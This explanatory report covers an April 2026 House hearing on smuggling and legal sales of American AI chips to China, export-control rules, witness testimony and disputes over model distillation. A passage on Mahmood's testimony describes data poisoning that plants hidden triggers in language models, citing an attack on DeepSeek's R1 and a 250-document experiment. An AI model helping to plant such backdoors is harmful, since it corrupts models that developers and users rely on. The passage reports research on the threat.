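# The April 2026 House hearing on AI chip smuggling to China

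## The hearing and the export rules behind it

On 16 April 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives held a public hearing, titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", on how Chinese companies obtain American artificial intelligence (AI) technology. Much of it concerned graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of these chips come from the Californian company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to export the most powerful ones to China. Chinese companies have continued to use them by buying some lawfully, renting some in data centres abroad and getting others through smugglers.

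The House's select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, or the Select Committee on China, held the hearing. It investigates and recommends, but it cannot send a bill to the House floor. The 2023 resolution that founded it gave it "no authority to take legislative action on any bill or resolution", and the same limit applies in the current Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025). The committee can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and its *Rules of the Select Committee* delegate the subpoena power to the chairman. It must give the House a report with findings and legislative proposals by 31 December 2026. Bills on export controls go through other committees. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a package of them a week after the hearing,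 according to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026). The select committee's chairman cosponsored one of those bills.

That chairman is John Moolenaar, a Republican from Michigan. The ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, is Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California. Khanna questioned the witnesses, but André Carson of Indiana gave the Democrats' opening statement. In *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement*, Carson agreed that the Commerce Department should go after those who break the rules, and argued that visa restrictions and cuts to research grants would do more to lose the American lead.

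The Select Committee Democrats' *Select Committee to Hold Hearing on China's Campaign to Steal America's AI* (2026) lists three witnesses: Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution; Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the Silverado Policy Accelerator; and Yusuf Mahmood, director of AI and emerging technology at the America First Policy Institute. All three work at think tanks. Nobody from the Justice Department, the Commerce Department or a chip company testified.

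### Moolenaar's claim

Moolenaar (2026), in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, called the smuggling of advanced AI chips "a pervasive threat facing law enforcement". He said that the Trump administration had disrupted multiple smuggling rings over the past year, and he cited a $2.5 billion case that the Justice Department had announced in March and that he said "would be the largest export control violation in U.S. history". The case consisted of allegations at the time, but *China's AI Chip Smuggling Threat Alarms US Lawmakers in Security Hearing*, a wire report that New Kerala carried the day after his statement, described him as calling it the largest violation, without the conditional "would be".

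Moolenaar argued more broadly that Chinese companies buy what the export rules allow and steal the rest at every level of the industry. The first level is chipmaking machines, and Chinese chipmakers bought $38 billion worth of them from foreign suppliers in 2024. The next is chips, and the last is AI models, which he said Chinese laboratories copy through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). He said there was demand for American chips because the Chinese alternative was weak. Huawei had announced that it would produce 750,000 of its 950PR chips, which he put at less than a week of American production after adjusting for quality.

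"Pervasive" is a claim about quantity, and the only figure he gave was a range, from tens of thousands of illegally obtained chips to several hundred thousand. The prosecutions can establish that smuggling rings existed and how large a particular one was, but the number of rings the authorities caught is weak evidence of how many they missed.

### GPUs, servers and the chips that recur

An AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers over and over, and nearly all of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. A GPU does thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few, and developers of leading models run thousands of GPUs together for weeks or months. Rosen (2026), who attended the hearing, reports in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* that Alperovitch ranked "compute", the processing power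 that trains and runs AI models, as the single most important input in the race.

Buyers usually order AI servers and rarely handle loose chips. An AI server is a computer that holds several GPUs, often eight, along with ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. A fast link lets the GPUs exchange results while they work on the same problem. Nvidia's version is called NVLink, and its speed was a major factor in the first round of export rules.

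Five Nvidia chips come up repeatedly in the court cases and licensing disputes. The table lists them by date and uses Nvidia's published specifications to compare their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training.

| Chip | Announced | Speed (A100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 1 |
| H100 | 2022 | 3.2 |
| L20 | 2023 | 0.4 |
| H200 | 2023 | 3.2 |
| B200 | 2024 | 7.2 |

Peak speed is a crude measure. The H200 and H100 have the same peak speed, but the H200 has much more memory and faster access to it, which helps a good deal when a trained model is answering users. The L20 does not follow the upward trend because Nvidia designed it for China, to stay below the American limits.

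### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. Before shipping, an exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going and who will use it. Any of the three can make a licence necessary.

An item's classification comes from the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods with both civilian and military uses. The list has entries for advanced AI chips (3A090) and for computers that contain them (4A090), so a chip is still controlled after it is installed in a server. Most American goods are not on the list. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *U.S. Export Controls and China* explains that such goods fall under the regulations in principle but are not controlled, and an exporter can normally ship them to an ordinary customer without a license.

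Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send listed chips to China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, or to Macau. BIS reviews applications under a published policy, which may be a "presumption of denial", meaning the applicant should expect a refusal, or "case-by-case review", meaning BIS weighs each application on its facts. In January 2026, three months before the hearing, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

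An export can require a licence because of its end user, the person or company that will use the goods, even when the destination alone would not require one. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that it regards as acting against US security or foreign policy interests, including Huawei. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company takes delivery. This rule covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, for example.

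Exporters had some reason to be unsure in the spring of 2026 whether the headquarters requirement still applied. In January 2025 the Biden administration folded it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a much larger scheme of worldwide licensing, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not settle the question until six weeks after the hearing, when its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the requirement had applied all along.

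US export rules also apply to goods after the first sale. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, and many servers never enter the United States. BIS regulates them under the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. It also regulates re-exports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A dealer in Malaysia who receives H100 servers and sends them on to Shenzhen needs a US licence for the second shipment, regardless of Malaysian law. Transshipment, which means sending goods through a third country, is legal in itself. It becomes diversion when the goods go to a place or user other than the one declared or licensed.

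The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes it a crime to "willfully" break the export rules, or to attempt, conspire or help to do so. The penalty is a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Courts generally take "willfully" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, so prosecutors in these cases rely heavily on messages, false paperwork and other signs of concealment. The Commerce Department can also impose civil penalties.

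### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

BIS built the present limits on AI chips in two steps a year apart. By the count of Congress's auditors at the GAO, it issued three rules in those two months, covering both chips and the equipment for making them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a separate and longer study with the subtitle *Advanced Semiconductors*, sets out how Nvidia responded to each step:

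- **October 2022:** BIS requires a licence for chips that exceed a limit on computing power and also a limit on the speed of the link to other chips. The A100 and H100 exceed both.
- **After October 2022:** Nvidia brings out the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with the link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second from the 600 of the A100.
- **October 2023:** BIS stops relying on link speed and judges chips by "total processing performance" and "performance density". The A800 and H800 now need a licence.
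- **November 2023:** The new limits and the headquarters test take effect. Nvidia announces the H20, L20 and L2, which fall below the new limits.

Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the main threshold of 4,800. The L20 scores about 1,900. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area. Without this second measure, a manufacturer could stay under the limit by selling several small chips that together do the work of a large one.

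The first version of the rule controlled a chip only if it failed both tests, so Nvidia needed to change only one specification to pass. Until BIS changed the rule, Chinese companies could buy the H800 without a licence, even though its raw computing power was close to the H100's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. The licence requirement BIS introduced in 2023 could stop further sales, but it did not affect chips that customers already owned.

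### What was legal in April 2026

The Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), published on the morning of the hearing, lists lawful chip purchases and smuggling as separate findings. Moolenaar also said China acquires American technology "legally and illegally". A title about stealing made that distinction easy to miss. The distinction also needs to be finer than legal and illegal, because chips, or the use of them, were reaching Chinese companies in four ways.

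One way a Chinese company can get a controlled chip is through a licensed sale. The exporter applies for a licence, BIS approves it, and the chip arrives with the US government's consent. Several members of Congress think such licences are a mistake, but the buyer has stolen nothing, and only a change in licensing policy, rather than better policing, would stop the sales.

Other sales need no licence. Nvidia designed the L20 so that it could sell the chip to an ordinary company in Shanghai without one. Non-Chinese buyers could also get far stronger chips without a licence. In April 2026, for example, BIS did not require one for the sale of B200 servers to a Malaysian-owned company for its own use in Malaysia. It added that requirement in November 2026 for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis,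 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Remote access means using chips in a data centre abroad, over the internet, without owning or importing them. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity this way falls outside the export regulations. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips it was not allowed to buy. Moolenaar described Chinese companies "building billion-dollar AI supercomputers" in countries like Malaysia and using them through the cloud to work around the controls. Whether that broke any rule depends on who owned the chips, which he did not say. Suppliers had needed a licence since November 2023 to sell them to a company with a Chinese parent. But if a Malaysian operator had bought the chips and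 rented them to Chinese customers, the 2009 position applied.

BIS narrowed that position with a rule, effective 19 November 2026, that requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply computing to Chinese companies on a large scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. This is fairly good evidence that the two were treated differently in April, though not conclusive, because the rule also contains what Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable" statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements.

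Smuggling is the remaining route, and the only one that is illegal by definition. It means moving a controlled chip to China, or to a Chinese user elsewhere, without the required licence. It often begins with a sale that looks lawful. For example, a company in Southeast Asia orders servers and declares that it will use them itself. The supplier may need no licence if the declaration is true, but if the company is a front, buying in its own name to hide the real end user, the same order is the first step in a crime. The supplier's liability then depends largely on what it knew. BIS tells exporters to look into "red flags" in an order, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the regulations hold a firm responsible for the end use of its goods only within the limits of a "knowledge" standard.

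## What the committee's report and the witnesses argued

*Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, the report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, contains eight findings. Three come under the heading "What China Can Buy" and five under "What China Must Steal". The committee proposed a remedy for each.

| Part | Finding | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | China is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment | MATCH Act |
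| Buy | Chinese companies lawfully buy large volumes of advanced AI chips | AI OVERWATCH Act and SCALE Act |
| Buy | Chinese companies use controlled chips abroad through the cloud | Remote Access Security Act |
| Steal | Servicing after the sale keeps restricted chipmaking tools running | MATCH Act |
| Steal | Shell companies order chips from foreign factories for hidden customers | Stricter checks by the factories |
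| Steal | Smuggling networks acquire restricted AI chips | Chip Security Act and STOP Shells Act |
| Steal | Chinese developers extract the abilities of American AI models by fraud | Treating this as industrial espionage |
| Steal | Weak enforcement and low penalties fail to deter | Higher penalties, more staff |

The committee used "steal" to cover more than theft. It wrote that some of the conduct exploits "newer seams that existing law does not always reach cleanly". Two of its recommendations appear to address these gaps. It wanted BIS to clarify that servicing a lawfully sold machine in an advanced Chinese factory breaks the export rules, and it wanted Congress to define distillation as a controlled transfer of technology. Neither step would be needed if the law already clearly covered the conduct. The clearest violations in the "steal" half are smuggling and the use of shell companies.

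The main shell-company example involves TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The committee cites Reuters reports that TSMC produced nearly three million chiplets (small chips that together form one processor) for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm. In October 2024 researchers found one of these chiplets inside a Huawei AI processor, although US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. The committee also lists six smuggling cases from February 2025 to March 2026, and says only one of them had produced a guilty plea.

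### Chipmaking tools and the MATCH Act

China's shortage of good chips stems from its lack of the best machines for making them. Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. The first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government in 2019 to keep those machines out of China, and Chinese factories still cannot produce 5-nanometre chips at scale. They can make 7-nanometre chips on older deep ultraviolet machines by exposing the same layer several times. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told the committee that this method severely reduces the share of usable chips and raises the cost of each one.

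The committee complains that controls on many other important tools apply only to particular Chinese chipmakers, so other buyers in China can get them freely. China's share of ASML's deep ultraviolet sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Controls on single factories also depend on knowing what each factory makes. American officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to visit one, and getting it can take months. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Huali Microelectronics was preparing a 7-nanometre production line in Shanghai, at a factory that was not on the Entity List.

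Moolenaar put China's purchases of foreign tools at $38 billion in 2024. Alperovitch (2026), in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, gave $51.1 billion for 2025. The two figures measure different things, so the gap of about a third between them can't be read as one year's growth. The $38 billion is what China spent with major toolmakers such as ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. It includes services and combines figures from each company's own financial year. The $51.1 billion is China's imports of chipmaking equipment from all countries, so it includes smaller suppliers, but import statistics normally leave out services.

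Alperovitch's own series does show long-term growth in imports, from $10.7 billion in 2016. The American share fell from 23% to 9% over the same period, though imports from the United States rose from about $2.5 billion to $4.6 billion. These figures probably understate what American companies sell, because some also build tools in Southeast Asia.

If most of the machines come from elsewhere, the United States cannot cut off the supply by restricting its own exports. The MATCH Act (H.R. 8170) would have the State and Commerce departments first seek matching restrictions from allies. The departments would then close any remaining gaps without the allies, for instance by applying the foreign direct product rule to tools that allied companies make with American technology. Controls on the most important tools would cover all of China, as would the ban on servicing them in advanced factories.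 Alperovitch supported the bill. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, which represents American producers, was more cautious. It judged in *In Hearing Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models* that the bill would ultimately need allied support to work.

Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by early December 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The MATCH Act was among the bills under discussion. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal,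 2026) described his approval as the last that three such bills needed, and the AI OVERWATCH Act as their centrepiece. Congressional leaders had not yet released the defence bill's final text, so it was still uncertain whether the MATCH Act would be in it.

### Alperovitch on computing power

Alperovitch argued that nearly every meaningful improvement in AI over the past decade came from using more computing power. The United States and China both have talented researchers and money, he wrote, so a lack of chips is what holds China back. He also expected AI systems to begin speeding up their own development at some point, and thought the first country with such systems might gain a lead that nobody could close. He concluded, "There should be no licenses granted for advanced AI chips to China, period."

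As evidence, he quoted DeepSeek's founder, who had said that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been funding. He also cited the smuggling cases, since people do not take such risks for goods they can do without. This is reasonable evidence of demand for American chips, but it does not show that chips are China's only shortage, and neither of the other witnesses thought they were.

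In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) listed China's weaknesses as capital, talent and semiconductors. Chan agreed about capital. He noted that Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. He was closer to Alperovitch on talent, citing the high proportion of Chinese researchers at leading AI conferences. The disagreement affects how much a chip ban can achieve, because if Chinese developers are also short of money, some of the gap in computing power would remain even if Washington approved every sale.

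One of Alperovitch's supporting claims is wrong. He wrote that the Defense Department had designated major Chinese technology firms, including Tencent, as "Military End Users", and that nobody should be allowed to supply such firms with any electronics. His footnote cites a January 2025 Pentagon list compiled under section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021. That list names "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States, and its main legal effect is to limit whom the Pentagon may do business with. Being on the list does not by itself create an export licence requirement. "Military end user" is a term from the export regulations, and the Commerce Department keeps a separate list of such companies, to which exporters need a licence to send certain goods.

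The two lists would be easy to confuse, but the difference mattered in 2026. Tencent was one of three companies that Beijing had approved to buy Nvidia's H200, according to a Reuters report in the committee's notes. The mistake does not affect Alperovitch's broader argument, which applies to every Chinese buyer, whichever list it is on. He wrote that Chinese law can compel any company in the country to cooperate with the military, so advanced chips sold to any of them might end up supporting it.

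Alperovitch also called for cloud providers to check who their customers are and for more use of civil penalties, which require less proof than a criminal conviction. His last concern was the older, "foundational" chips that every device needs. China aims to supply 56% of the world's semiconductors by 2030, and he warned that it could then withhold foundational chips to retaliate against export controls. The Coalition for a Prosperous America reported that he told the hearing an iPhone has 150 of them and three advanced chips.

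### Chan on what the controls cost

Chan agreed that export controls had slowed Chinese AI developers in the near term. He doubted that the effect would last, because the controls had also pushed the Chinese government and Chinese companies to build a supply chain without American technology. Domestic chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to the research firm IDC, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. These figures show that Chinese chipmakers now have customers who would once have bought from Nvidia, but they are a poor guide to chip quality because the controls removed Nvidia's best products from the market.

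Moolenaar had presented Huawei's plan to make 750,000 of its 950PR chips as a sign of weakness, while Chan cited the same number as a sign of progress. Both readings are defensible. The total is small compared with American output, but it would be a large increase for Huawei. According to the committee's report, US officials had estimated that the company could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Chan added that Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026. Both figures are targets, and Chan acknowledged that Chinese factories still have trouble producing advanced chips in volume.

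It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused. Chan himself dated China's plan to lead in every major part of the chip industry to 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips. He attributed China's urgency to American policy, starting with the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei. That seems plausible, but nobody can observe how quickly China would have moved without that policy.

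Chan also questioned whether there was a single race. He said Chinese policymakers care less about building an AI that matches humans at everything than about spreading AI through factories, hospitals and government offices. Chinese developers have concentrated on making their models more efficient. Many of these models use a "mixture of experts" design, which runs only part of the model for each piece of text, and some store their numbers at lower precision to save memory. Chinese developers also release many of their models for anyone to download, and these have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. If Chan is right, a lead in computing power matters less than Alperovitch supposed, and the committee's claim that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without foreign equipment, chips and models is too strong.

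Chan wanted the United States to keep export controls on the most advanced chips and on buyers with links to the Chinese military, but to put most of its effort into other things. His first priority was electricity, since China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. He also asked for support for open American models and for more computing power for university researchers. His written testimony takes no position on the H200 licences, the most immediate dispute about chips at the time.

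### Mahmood on theft and sabotage

Mahmood said little about chip smuggling in his testimony. He argued that China cannot win fairly and therefore copies American models, steals trade secrets and may turn to sabotage. He also thought China might eventually nationalise its AI industry. A brief he published the same day, *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026), calls these methods a "coordinated campaign".

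Mahmood's evidence is strongest on trade secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Ding had taken more than two thousand pages of documents about Google's AI technology. The evidence is weaker on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use immediately. Mahmood relied on a report in which industry insiders said they believed that foreign states regularly steal weights, and he did not identify a confirmed theft by China.

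Mahmood cited no case of Chinese sabotage. He described model poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that a developer later uses as training data, so that the finished model misbehaves when its input contains a hidden trigger. In one of his examples, a Western researcher did this to DeepSeek's R1 model by altering public web pages. Another was an experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to put a trigger into models with 13 billion parameters, and larger models did not need more. These examples are good evidence that poisoning can work, but not that China has tried it. Mahmood went well beyond them when he wrote that Chinese operatives would succeed against American developers "if not deterred or stopped".

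He also gave too little evidence for the word "coordinated". Ding had met Chinese intelligence officers, and the Chinese state subsidises electricity for AI data centres, but neither fact shows that the government directs what companies such as DeepSeek do to American models. In the brief, Mahmood recommended that the US intelligence agencies produce a formal estimate of, among other things, how far the state supports the theft. This sensible proposal implies that the extent of state support is not yet known.

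Mahmood mostly proposed ways to protect American developers: security standards, exercises in which government hackers test the developers' defences, and protection for employees who report weaknesses. He also wanted Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, $50 million to $100 million a year. The center had received $30 million in total since 2023. Mahmood did not endorse any of the bills, because his institute's charitable status keeps it from supporting specific legislation.

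### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is an ordinary technique, and American developers permit some uses of it. Their complaint is about companies that open accounts under false pretences, send enormous numbers of questions to a model and train a competitor on the answers, which the terms of service forbid. Three of them published accusations in February 2026:

- **OpenAI** told the committee in a memo that most of the activity it had seen appeared to come from China, and occasionally from Russia. It said that DeepSeek had disguised the source of its requests by sending them through third parties.
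- **Anthropic** accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
- **Google** reported a sharp rise in attempts against its Gemini models, including a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. It did not attribute the rise to China alone.

Moolenaar said that the three companies had "verified" distillation by Chinese laboratories. The companies are well placed to detect it because they hold the account records, but they also compete with the firms they accuse. Speakers at the hearing focused on DeepSeek, yet MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, leaving roughly 3 million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together. Mahmood also noted that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT. This is some evidence of distillation, but a model can also learn to do this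 from the many web pages that quote ChatGPT.

The committee looked into how Chinese users reach models that American companies do not offer in China. It described a market of resellers who pass requests along, one of whom was handling more than $1 million of usage a day. The committee noted in its report that it had not confirmed whether the American developers knew of each service or had linked it to abuse. It also argued that entities answerable to the Chinese state can read every prompt and answer because the traffic runs over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom. That does not follow, because such traffic is normally encrypted and the carriers cannot necessarily read it. The resellers are the more likely weak point, since they handle the requests themselves.

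Mahmood and Chan disagreed mainly about how much distillation has helped. Mahmood pointed out that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by a steady seven months or so, and argued that such a regular gap would result from copying each new American model but hardly from independent research. But the seven-month figure, from the research group Epoch AI, is an average since 2023, and the first distillation attack Mahmood described dates from early 2025. Earlier copying may have gone unnoticed. Chinese developers could also keep a steady distance by learning from published research, or by waiting until they could afford the necessary computing power. Chan considered the campaigns serious but held that distillation can improve a model only so much, and that Chinese laboratories had published genuine innovations. Mahmood conceded that the effect is "hard to estimate".

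The United States was still working out its response in April. Carson told the hearing that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had formed the Frontier Model Forum a week earlier to stop the copying, but the forum already existed and had published a brief on the subject in February. The committee asked BIS to consider putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which would make it harder for them to buy American goods but would probably not stop them from querying American models. On 23 April the White House issued a memo on distillation, and the Select Committee on China published a statement by Moolenaar supporting the administration's action. Moolenaar had cosponsored the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which was part of the House Foreign Affairs Committee's package.

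### The Democrats' questions and criticism

Khanna asked the witnesses whether distillation was the most significant threat. Their answers appear in the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). Chan called it a major issue and said that access to computing power was "up there". Mahmood said the country was not in a position to safeguard model weights. Alperovitch attributed China's rapid progress to distillation and access to American chips. This was a little softer than his written statement that "it all comes down to compute", but the two are consistent because a developer needs chips to train on the answers it has collected from another model.

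Khanna then asked whether Congress should strengthen the Commerce Department's AI institute, and Mahmood and Chan both said it should. Mahmood is from a think tank aligned with President Trump, so this was one of the hearing's few points of agreement across party lines that did not involve China's conduct.

Carson was more critical of the administration. He objected to its visa restrictions, including a $100,000 fee on a type of visa that many AI researchers use. He also said that the Defense Department was trying to put a leading AI company out of business over a contract dispute, referring to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. "Killing Claude doesn't help us beat China," he said. Carson and Mahmood drew opposite conclusions from an estimate, based on undergraduate degrees, that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions come from China. Mahmood saw these researchers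 as a security risk because Chinese law obliges citizens to assist the intelligence services. Carson said that the United States needed them and should welcome them.

Other Democrats had narrower concerns. Greg Stanton of Arizona said the United States still lacked capacity for advanced packaging, the step in which a factory joins separate chips into a finished processor. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii worried that the country was giving up its role in the international bodies that oversee AI.

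The sharpest disagreement on the committee over chip sales was between its two leaders, and it predated the hearing. In February 2026, Khanna said he was open to selling China older Nvidia chips once the United States had a two- or three-year lead, as Nellis reported for Reuters. He ruled out selling the current Blackwell chips and the coming Rubin chips, and stopped short of endorsing Trump's decision to allow sales of the H200. His predecessor as the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, had cosponsored a bill to block those sales. Moolenaar replied that Chinese companies train models on American chips, including older ones, and then give the models to the military.

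## Chips that China could buy legally

When Khanna and Moolenaar argued about older chips in February 2026, the Commerce Department had already opened a way to sell them. The House Select Committee on the CCP described two legal ways for Chinese companies to get American AI chips. They can buy chips just weak enough to need no licence, such as Nvidia's L20 and L2. For stronger chips of the previous generation, such as Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X, the seller can apply for a licence, which BIS considers case by case. The committee expected the H200 to become a major new source of computing power for China within months. US officials approved sales of almost 880,000 such chips in half a year, but the Chinese government let only a small part of them into the mainland.

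### Where the limits lie

A chip needs a licence for export to China if its total processing performance, which is its speed multiplied by the bit length, is 4,800 or more. The L20 scores 119.5 × 16 = 1,912. The H200 scores 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, more than three times the limit.

In January 2026 BIS added a higher limit of 21,000, which separates chips it will consider licensing from those it will normally refuse. The table uses Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* for the H200 and MI325X scores and Nvidia's specifications for the other two chips.

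| Chip | Speed (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | Score | Sale to an ordinary buyer in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| L20 | 119.5 | 1,912 | No licence needed |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | Case-by-case review |
| MI325X | 1,300 | 20,800 | Case-by-case review |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

The January rule also has a ceiling on memory speed, of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 reaches 4,800 and the MI325X 6,000.

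A low score does not always exempt a chip from the licence requirement, because BIS also considers performance density, the score per square millimetre. A chip that scores 1,600 or more is controlled if its density is at least 3.2. The L20 falls outside this rule because its density is about 3.14. The L2 is smaller and has a density of roughly 5.2, but the rule does not cover it because it scores only 1,544. Each chip is less than 4% below the relevant threshold.

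The H20 was Nvidia's strongest chip for China under the 2023 limits. The committee rightly left it off its list of chips that need no licence, since the Commerce Department began requiring one in April 2025, although the H20 scored below the published thresholds. That summer the administration agreed to license it in return for 15% of the revenue, and Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying it. Much the same happened with the H200 a year later.

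The committee acknowledged that sales of the L20 and L2 had been "relatively limited", probably in part because they are poor chips for training large models. A buyer would need about eight L20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H200, and the L20 has no NVLink.

### The licensing rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of H200 and MI325X chips to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the licensing change into effect on 15 January. Applications that met a series of conditions would now be reviewed case by case instead of facing a presumption of denial. BIS could still refuse an application that met them all, and the presumption of denial still applied to any application without the necessary certifications.

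The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them on. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments that start in another country and for Chinese companies' operations outside China, so Tencent, for example, had a better chance of getting H200s in Shenzhen than in Singapore.

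A company may export to China and Macau no more than half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS counts from the chip's first commercial shipment. If American customers had received a million H200s since then, Nvidia could send 500,000 to China. The H200 had been on sale for well over a year when the rule took effect, so American purchases had already raised the limit.

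**Supply.** The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any current or future American order for its advanced chips, or divert factory capacity from chips of similar or better quality for American users. BIS wrote the second condition about "foundry capacity", meaning the factories that make processors. It did not mention memory chips, which come from different companies and were also scarce.

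The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use, a military user or weapons programmes, and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List. Being on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, as Tencent was, does not disqualify a buyer.

A Chinese cloud company could buy H200s and rent them to someone who would never have got a licence. BIS therefore requires the exporter to obtain a description of how the buyer screens its customers and a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Unless BIS agrees, a buyer that rents out the chips must not give the weights of models trained on them to any user not disclosed in the application. The exporter must also describe the site's physical security.

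An independent laboratory in the United States must check every shipment of chips before it leaves. The laboratory must have no financial interest in the sale, and it may test a sample that it chooses itself. It confirms the processing score, the amount and speed of the memory, and the speed of the links to other chips.

The test can catch an exporter that ships a stronger chip than it declared, but it cannot show who uses the chip afterwards, which is harder to police. Most of the information about users has to come from the Chinese buyer. BIS reserved the right to check it by any method it considered appropriate, but American officials need Beijing's permission to inspect a site in China.

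The government charged the 25% payment as a tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes this detour through the United States as a way to collect the money.

### Approvals and deliveries

Two weeks after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved H200 purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The committee cited this in April, along with reports that more than 400,000 chips could reach China's leading AI companies. But in May, Reuters found that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 and that none had received any.

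Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His answer covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

The first sizeable deliveries came a few weeks later. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Reuters story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By then Beijing was issuing its own import licences case by case. James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

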